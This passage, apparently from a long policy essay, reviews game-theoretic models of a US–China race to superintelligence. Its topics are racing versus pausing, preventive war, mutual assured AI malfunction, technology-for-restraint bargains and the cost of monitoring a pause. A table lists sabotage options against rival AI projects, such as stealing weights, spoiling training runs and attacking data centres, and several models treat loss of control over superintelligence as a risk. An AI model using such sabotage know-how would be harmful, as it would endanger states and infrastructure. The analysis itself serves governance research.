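where C is a country's income per round when both hold back and F is its income when it accelerates alone. In the example with B at 0, restraint has to earn at least 1.1 more per round than acceleration if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and 10 more if it has a 50 per cent chance. The nearer AGI seems, the less the income along the way can offset the prize.

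Restraint is easier if each country threatens to accelerate for good once the other has done so. If the income per round is the same whatever the countries do, the condition becomes

(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

A country that breaks the agreement gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Even if the loser would get nothing (B = 0), mutual restraint holds as long as AGI has less than an even chance of arriving in that time. A quick response can therefore keep both countries restrained, but only if each can see what the other is doing.

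*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also separates the final prize from the income earned during the race. In its model, a developer that ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers that finish together share the prize, and those that lose get none of it.

In a short race, the prize matters most. If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 per cent. But safe behaviour spreads only once the risk exceeds 78 per cent, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one usually loses the whole prize. In a very long race, where income along the way matters more, safe developers do better at a risk of 60 per cent.

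### When restraint is the only equilibrium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when pausing work on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, if the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1, the winner takes everything, and at W = 0, losing is worth as much as winning. If the winner loses control, every state suffers a harm C, which can exceed the value of winning.

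A state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races is faster but has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins. The outcome also depends on the capability gap between the two states and on uncertainty, σ, which determines how reliably the more capable state wins.

When C is 1 and σ is 0.1, two equally capable states each have an even chance of winning if both pause or both race. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent. A state that wins by racing gets 1 with probability 0.85 and −1 with probability 0.15, an average of 0.70. If the loser gets nothing, racing against a state that pauses is therefore worth 0.82 × 0.70, or 0.57. The same method gives the other payoffs.

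| Own choice | Rival's choice | Loser gets 0 | Loser gets 0.5 | Loser gets 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| **Equilibrium** | | **Both race** | **Both race or both pause** | **Both pause** |

Raising only the loser's payoff turns a race into a mutual pause. Racing is the only equilibrium when that payoff is below about 0.23, and a mutual pause is the only one when it is above about 0.80. Between those values, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

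In the RAND model, a higher payoff for coming second never rules out a race unless it exceeds the payoff for coming first. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives a different result because it assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. A state that pauses while its rival races still makes the world safer, because it may win. If the loser's share is large enough, the state values that added safety more than a better chance of coming first, so it pauses.

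The paper calls the three equilibria in the table Preemption (both race), Trust (either outcome is stable) and Safe Harmony (both pause). In a fourth situation, Subversion, only the follower races, and this requires a capability gap. Suppose C is 2, the loser gets nothing and the leader is ahead by 0.2. That lead is slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing. The leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, so it pauses whatever the follower does. The follower races because that raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38. If the loser got 0.4 instead of nothing, the follower would pause too.

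*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a compatible result with a different model. In that model, when the competitors are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

The 15 per cent risk of disaster rests partly on a survey in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a comparable disaster. The survey supports assuming a substantial risk, but not an exact figure. If the risk were 5 per cent, and the speed gained by racing were reduced to match, the harm from a disaster would have to be 2.9 times the value of winning, rather than 1.6 times, for two equal states to sustain a pause (if the loser gets nothing).

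The word "pause" is also slightly misleading, because in the equations one of the two states still wins when both pause, and the other loses. The equations therefore describe slow, safe development better than a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed. But a government gives up far less by founding an institute than by pausing, so founding one is weak evidence that it fears an uncontrolled AI more than it fears coming second.

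### What rivals know about each other

In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck. How much a lead matters depends on a number they call decisiveness, m. A state with a lead of 0.1 in performance wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 5 and 99 per cent if m is 50. The loser gets 1 − η if the winner avoids disaster, so η plays the same role as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

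More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. If states don't know how capable they are, halving η doubles the level of safety they choose, up to the maximum.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop most of their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. The race is therefore usually safer when states share information than when each knows only its own capability.

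A state that does not know how far behind its rival is may rush for fear of losing, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Scientists on the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety partly because they thought Germany might catch up, although Germany was never close. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

Each government can see only part of its rival's progress in AI. Independent tests show that Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so the US and Chinese governments both know they have a close competitor. But developers can hide their best models, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes restraint harder to sustain.

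### Whether a larger prize justifies a race

Abraham and colleagues treat the value of being first and the danger as separate quantities, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they are linked. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would let one state overpower all others. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it.

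In the RAND model, this would mean that the danger, c, rises with the prize, A − B. If c is a fixed fraction, k, of the prize, racing is the better choice in every case only when 0.5 − x exceeds k, whatever the size of the prize. With x at 0.3, restraint becomes possible once the danger is worth more than a fifth of the prize.

On this argument, racing rarely makes sense. Rivals could keep up if progress were gradual, and a leap sudden enough to bring a lasting monopoly would also bring a high risk of disaster.

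The argument is weakest for AI that would give its owner a large military advantage without threatening human survival. For example, an AI far better than its rivals at finding software flaws could provide such an advantage for a year. The prize would then be large and c small, so the race would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States would build superintelligence despite the danger. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China builds superintelligence if it holds back. Because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it sees going ahead as the smaller risk.

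Holding back can become the better choice if coming second is less terrible. Suppose the United States expects to catch up soon and therefore considers a Chinese lead only 40 per cent as bad as extinction, and that China also has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. The expected loss from holding back is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 9.2 per cent of the loss from extinction, compared with 10 per cent from going ahead. The two options break even when a Chinese lead is 44 per cent as bad as extinction.

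### Short monopolies and close rivals

None of these models includes how long the winner remains the only country with AGI. An extension of the RAND example shows why this matters. Suppose AGI is worth 10 a year to any country that has it, over ten years, and that the first country gets another 30 for each year it is alone. If the second country follows after L years, A − B is 40L. With x at 0.3 and c at 10, racing is the only equilibrium if L is more than 15 months. If both countries expect a lag of six months, A − B is 20 and mutual restraint is possible.

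This calculation assumes that the second country catches up. If the first country instead uses its six-month lead to stop the other for good, A − B is 400. An 8 per cent chance of this is enough to make racing the only equilibrium again. The argument that AI spreads quickly therefore supports restraint only if governments are very confident that a short lead cannot become permanent.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that analysts disagree about whether a lead would last. President Trump has publicly sided with those who think coming first is decisive ("WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"). According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

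In the models, both states generally value winning equally, but one state's belief that the loser gets nothing may be enough to start a race. In the table of payoffs for a pause, suppose one state believes this and the other thinks the loser gets 0.5. The first races whatever its rival does. The second prefers a mutual pause, but once it sees its rival racing, it does better to race too (0.49 against 0.41). If it thought the loser would get 0.9, it would pause even if its rival raced.

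A rival that catches up shortens the leader's expected monopoly, but it also makes the leader more likely to lose. In the equations of Roussel and colleagues, a state's temptation to race is proportional to the winner's advantage times the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. When a follower closes a gap of 0.2, the leader's chance of losing rises from 12 to 50 per cent, which makes racing about four times as tempting. The leader becomes less inclined to race only if the winner's advantage also falls by more than 76 per cent.

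As the gap narrows, the follower should become less keen to race, because its chance of losing falls from 88 per cent to 50 and being second harms it less. The leader should become keener to race. If the gap between American and Chinese AI closed, this model would predict more pressure for a race from Washington than from Beijing.

Expecting a monopoly to be brief can also make it last longer. A government with that expectation may decide that its own frontier programme is not worth the money and danger. But if its rivals decide the same and stop, a state that continues will have no competitor to end its monopoly. Being first then becomes more valuable, and racing becomes attractive again.

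How much the followers' withdrawal lengthens the monopoly depends on why the monopoly was expected to be short. If followers rely on their own research, withdrawing lengthens it a great deal. If they mostly copy the leader, they can stay close behind without trying to be first, as long as they keep enough chips and researchers to use what they copy.

### Firms, other states and partial copying

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies work. But losing to a domestic rival can harm a company as much as losing to a foreign one, so the prize for being first can be small for a state and large for its companies.

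In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms. As in their *Racing to Ruin*, the race is not winner-take-all, because a firm that is behind keeps earning. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research advances. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. In between, both are equilibria.

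Suppose both firms' incomes grow by 10 per cent a year if they race and by 4 per cent if they keep pace with safety. Both are better off keeping pace once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 6 per cent a year. Under restraint, the firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits. It gives up its lead voluntarily because advancing further would endanger its own income.

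In most versions of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a third or fourth state makes the race more dangerous, but only if enmity (how bad each team considers a rival's win) stays the same. More competitors also mean a shorter exclusive period, so losing may be less harmful. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so going from two teams to five leaves it unchanged if enmity falls from 1 to 0.4. Whether extra states would make losing that much less harmful is unknown.

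Roussel and colleagues end their game when one state develops superintelligence. This leaves out the loser's next move, which is the most important omission for the question of exclusive control. They acknowledge that the loser might still try to build its own superintelligence. That would reduce the winner's advantage but also create a second risk of losing control of a superintelligence.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a similar case, in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows, because each state bears the burden of its own precautions while both benefit from them. The spread of AI can therefore weaken the motive to race and still leave the world less safe if the states that catch up are careless.

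A leader can also deliberately raise the follower's payoff. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcement. But when technological leadership is very valuable, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

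## Stopping a monopoly by threat, or sharing it by agreement

A state that leads in a technology can try to keep its monopoly by attacking a rival programme instead of staying ahead of it, and a state that is behind can attack the leader to prevent a monopoly. Either side can also offer a bargain. Threats and bargains both depend on how much each side can see of the other's work and how quickly it can react.

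### When a preventive attack pays

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models two states that bargain over a continuing stream of benefits, such as those from territory. Either can start a war at any time. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, and the war damages both sides. Either state may acquire a new weapon in any period, and a state is more likely to win a war if only it has the weapon.

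No state can credibly promise not to exploit a weapon once it has one. The only state with the weapon therefore expects its rival to demand more after acquiring it too, and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Bas and Coe find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Two states divide benefits totalling 100, and in peacetime each gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning while it alone has the weapon, but only a 50 per cent chance once its rival has it too, so the rival's success would reduce the leader's share by 30. The leader would lose 10 by fighting a war. If the rival will succeed with probability q, the leader can expect 80 − 30q from waiting and 80 − 10 = 70 from attacking, so it does better by attacking when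 q is greater than one third.

The example leaves out concessions the rival might make to avoid an attack. Bas and Coe think concessions can keep the peace when a weapon changes little, but that when it changes a lot, the rival would have to give up so much that its survival would be in danger.

How long a rival's gains last matters for AI, because the leader usually has something newer by the time a follower catches up. If the leader in the example expected to regain its advantage halfway through the period at stake, it would lose only 15 from the rival's success, and attacking would be worthwhile only if that success were more than two-thirds likely. A rival that matches one capability after seven months is therefore a weak reason for war, much weaker than a rival about to build a system that could stop everyone else from catching up.

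Bas and Coe quote a private note from June 1946 in which President Truman wrote of building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. He never ordered such an attack, and the American monopoly ended three years later. Bas and Coe suggest that the United States held back partly because it expected the Soviets to need much longer to build a bomb. Waiting made sense if, as General Groves forecast, they would not have one until 1960 or later. Other accounts emphasise moral qualms or a lack of readiness for war. The United States had reason to doubt its readiness, since it had only nine bombs in 1946.

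The same model fits the wars that followed the arrival of firearms in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. Maori tribes that had just acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none, and Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes attacked before their neighbours could get muskets too.

War can also break out before anyone has the new weapon. This is more likely when one side has a better chance of getting it first, or when both expect a war as soon as one of them has it. A follower in an AI race could be in this position if it believes the leader will soon have superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else.

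### Acting on poor evidence

In the 2012 model, each state knows that the other is trying to get the weapon, but not how much progress it has made. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) lets a state choose whether to start a programme at all. If its rival can see that choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from starting one, and peace prevails. If the state can hide its programme, it may try to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

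Suppose the leader in the example thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme, and that any such programme would certainly succeed if left alone. The leader's spies would find 60 per cent of such programmes and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a secret programme falls to 29 per cent, and the leader does not attack. If the spies could find only 40 per cent of programmes and found nothing, the chance would fall only to 37.5 per cent, which is above the one-in-three threshold for attacking. The leader would then attack, although the rival probably has no programme.

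In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) argue that a state with an imperfect view of a rival's nuclear programme waits to attack until the programme seems close to success. Whether the state learns of the rival's progress in time is partly luck, so the rival may acquire a weapon by surprise, or there may be a crisis or a mistaken war.

With AI, the time between a clear warning and success could be very short. In Gan's scenario of accelerating research, the leader takes three months to get from the halfway point to AI that surpasses human scientists. A rival that waited for the halfway point would have those three months to notice, decide and strike.

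### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states that are behind in AI could prevent a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt to get one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed itself. A state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Its rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to try.

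Hendrycks and colleagues think that the major powers are already in this situation. An attacker could choose from increasingly severe measures.

| Measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, getting into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power plant |
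| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Covert sabotage is hard to prove because training runs often go wrong on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, but say that no above-ground data centre can currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

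The threat can deter only if each side can recognise a bid for superintelligence and knows beforehand how the other would respond. Spying can supply some of this information. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections similar to those under the Open Skies Treaty, which let unarmed aircraft fly over other countries to check for hidden deployments. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections, examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility is building a prohibited model. This would protect ordinary AI services from attack and keep inspectors from learning commercial secrets.

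Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest agreeing not to fortify data centres. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other, and they think AI projects should stay vulnerable for the same reason. Building data centres far from cities would reduce deaths from an attack.

The scheme doesn't guarantee that escalation stops at a particular point. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on governments to make the sequence of responses clear beforehand, so that a state whose data centre suffers a cyberattack doesn't mistake it for the start of a war. But the milder measures deter partly because harsher ones could follow, and a government that has publicly threatened them may find it hard to back down.

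If the threats work, they prevent a monopoly on superintelligence by keeping both the leader and the follower from getting it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want this standoff to last for decades. They expect states to accept more inspections in order to develop better AI without being attacked.

### Whether the threat would hold

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not carry over to artificial general intelligence. The first state to get it would have an almost unlimited monopoly, so each state has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before another does. The essay concludes that more chips and bigger models would only bring disaster sooner.

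This objection depends on whether the racing state could finish before its rivals struck. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a government project to build superintelligence in the desert would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack. That answers the objection well if the project needs years of construction, but less well if it is a training run that lasts a few months inside an existing commercial data centre.

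If sabotage does the attacker little harm, the threat of it is more credible, but governments would also act on much weaker evidence. In the preventive-war example, the attacker loses 10 by going to war, so war is worthwhile only if the chance of the rival's success exceeds 33 per cent. If the attacker loses only 1 through sabotage, that threshold falls to 3.3 per cent. Retaliation would increase the attacker's loss and make governments more careful.

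Hendrycks and colleagues say that a project can expect sabotage if any rival considers it an unacceptable risk, so more rivals make an attack more likely. If each of five rivals independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding back, a project would escape attack about one time in three.

A successful attack may only delay the project. Bas and Coe point out that a limited attack would do less damage than a war but might have to be repeated. If the attacker loses 1 unit with each act of sabotage and delays its rival by six months, it needs 20 attacks to hold the rival back for ten years. It then loses 20 units, twice as much as it would lose in the war.

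Technical progress could weaken the threat too. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites a warning by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that new technology can make deterrence temporary. Data centres are good targets only as long as frontier training needs very large ones. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that AI development may eventually need less centralisation or computing power, and suggest that AI-assisted inspections could help then.

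Leaders can also use sabotage to keep a monopoly, and they may be better at it than followers. The strongest closed models can write browser exploits that Kimi K3 could not, and a leader with such tools might quietly spoil a follower's training runs for years. MAIM is therefore more likely to prevent a monopoly when the two states have similar cyber capabilities than when one is far behind.

### Technology in return for restraint

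A leader can also offer a follower benefits in return for not competing. Stafford and Trager base their proposal for such a deal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Some of them were on a 1958 American list of countries that could build a bomb within ten years, so the superpowers had good reason to listen. The final text of 1968 required its members to share civilian nuclear technology.

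About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty for this, though the evidence they cite is mixed. States that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, while states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue a bomb and eventually get one.

In one model of an AI race, two states make ordinary discoveries, any of which might be the last step to a transformative system. They can agree that the follower stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

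The leader benefits because it is sure to be first. The follower gets technology without paying for the research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader tries out untested systems.

Whether both sides agree to share depends on how far the follower is behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a follower that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race, because the follower poses little threat. Both prefer the bargain only when the gap is two discoveries. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing the race to a quarter, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because it has less to lose from a race.

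Paying the follower in cash can fail where sharing technology works. The leader keeps pulling ahead while it pays, so the follower's threat to start racing again weakens until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this will not agree to the deal. Cash works in some cases where technology sharing does not, for example if discoveries are rare enough that the payments would continue for a long time.

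The bargain can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. If the leader cannot see whether the follower does research in secret, the follower may still keep its promise if the transformative system is probably a long way off or if an accident would be very damaging. If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one discovery on each of a series of fixed dates. That agreement may collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new for a long time may run out of discoveries to share, and the follower cannot tell whether it has run out or is cheating.

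This kind of bargain preserves exclusive control of the most important technology. The follower agrees to let the leader reach the transformative system alone and keep the last discovery to itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left nuclear weapons with the five states it recognised as nuclear powers, although it committed them to disarm eventually.

AI would be harder than nuclear technology to divide into a part to share and a part to withhold. Civilian nuclear knowledge also helps a weapons programme, but a bomb needs materials that inspectors can look for. A method for training ordinary AI models may be what a follower needs to build the next frontier model. The follower may also already be getting much of what the leader could offer. In Gan's scenario, the follower makes most of its early progress through diffusion, without promising anything in return. A crackdown on distillation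 and theft would therefore give the leader more to trade.

### Publishing for everyone

A leader could also prevent a monopoly by publishing its work and asking for nothing in return. If every developer published its methods and weights immediately, no state would be the only one that knew how to build a frontier system, but states with more chips could still train and run larger systems.

Publication also closes the gap between leader and follower that makes a bargain attractive. In Stafford and Trager's example, a follower that is only one discovery behind prefers to race. A leader that published everything would bring its rivals that close and have nothing left to offer them in exchange for restraint. Publication therefore makes a monopoly less likely but may make the race more intense.

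States that depend on published models also depend on developers continuing to release them. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing weights once open models become dangerous enough. They add that some licences restrict use. The licence for Llama, Meta's open-weight model, prohibited most military uses.

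### A joint programme of middle powers

In a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers build frontier models together. They use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have researchers, data and chips, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The partners would share the cost of training, which is roughly the same however many countries use the model. They would do most of the work at a few central sites. Member states would oversee the project, but its managers could make decisions without waiting for every government to agree.

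The memo estimates that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that its computing cluster will cost about $21 billion. The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing centres, roughly the price of one such cluster. American companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. In October 2025 the rest of the G7 combined had about 7 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States and a third as much as China.

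Abecassis and colleagues do not think the partnership has to match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier with less money. But Mistral has since fallen behind, according to Jonas Geiping, and developers with little computing power seem to keep up partly by copying the leaders. A project that mostly copied would leave its members dependent on those leaders.

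The memo is more persuasive about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who have moved to the United States, so it shows whom the partnership could try to recruit. Good salaries and a public purpose might attract some of them, but only if they also had enough chips.

For now those chips would be American. According to the memo, its plan assumes continued access to foreign hardware, and ending this dependence would take separate investment in chipmaking. A joint programme would therefore need American consent to reach the frontier, as its members' national programmes do. Washington might find it harder to refuse a large group of allies than a single country. If the partnership did reach the frontier, its members' different interests would make it harder for them than for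 a single state to agree on withholding the technology from everyone else.

### Paying to monitor a pause

The United States and China could also agree to pause frontier development. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, they would do so from 2035 to 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and because nobody could verify it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how much verification two countries would be willing to pay for.

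Each country in his game either pauses or advances. A country's payoff is 1 for surviving plus another 4 for full strategic control, and the two countries split the 4 equally if they make the same choice. Advancing reduces the payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

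| A country's payoff | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **It advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both sides advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0. If both paused, each would get 1.5 more, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

Monitoring works if it makes a country expect to do better by complying than by cheating. Complying is worth 2.5. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time, but only 1.0 if the other country finds out and starts racing again. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent.

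The amount of monitoring needed depends on how long the other country has to react, which Gan measures by the follower's catch-up time. At the start of the pause, this time is 12 months, and enough monitoring costs each country 0.86. Halving the time doubles the cost.

The time to react to a secret programme keeps shrinking during the pause because both countries continue to add chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a programme that starts later catches up faster, even though the capability gap has not changed.

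| Month of the pause | Time to react | Cost of monitoring | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

After 18.9 months, the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause for each country, and the agreement is no longer sustainable. Plan A calls for a pause more than three times that long. Even during the first 18.9 months, both countries may race, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium.

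The limit moves a great deal when Gan changes his assumptions.

| Change | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the example ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
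| Diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, not 81 | 2.5 |

The last row shows that a pause is hardest to sustain against a follower that does its own research, because such a follower's progress does not slow as it catches up. If China relies less on American knowledge than Gan assumes, a pause would end much sooner.

Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. With the higher risks that his AI scenario produces, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to race is not credible until six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and the pause is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

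Monitoring can deter a country from cheating without ensuring that cheating would fail. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

Threats of sabotage could make a pause easier to sustain. Suppose the other country responded to cheating by disabling the secret programme, without any further loss to itself, and this reduced the cheating country's payoff from 1.0 to 0. A 22 per cent chance of timely discovery would then be enough to deter cheating, and by Gan's figures the pause could be sustained for about 30 months instead of 19.

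A limit on chips would address the problem more directly. In the model, monitoring gets more expensive only because computing power grows, so if neither country could add chips, the time to react would stay the same. Inspectors already count chips under Plan A, which would make such a limit easier to enforce.

### What a pause does to the lead

During a pause, the leader gains no new capabilities but keeps the ones that only it has. A follower that is six months behind when a two-year pause begins is no closer to matching them when it ends. The pause therefore extends the leader's exclusive hold on those capabilities by about the length of the pause.

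The leader's position still weakens. When the pause ends, it has the same advantage in capability, but it would have less time to respond if it stopped again. After two years, the follower could catch up with a halted leader in less than six months instead of 12.

The safety gained from the pause depends partly on what happens to the follower once the leader completes its programme. In Gan's simulations, a 24-month pause by both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent if all danger ends when the first country completes its programme, for example because that country intervenes to stop the other. If the follower also completes its programme, the pause reduces the chance only from 99 per cent to 79 per cent. Making the follower do as much safety research as the leader would narrow that difference without requiring either country to shut down the other's programme.
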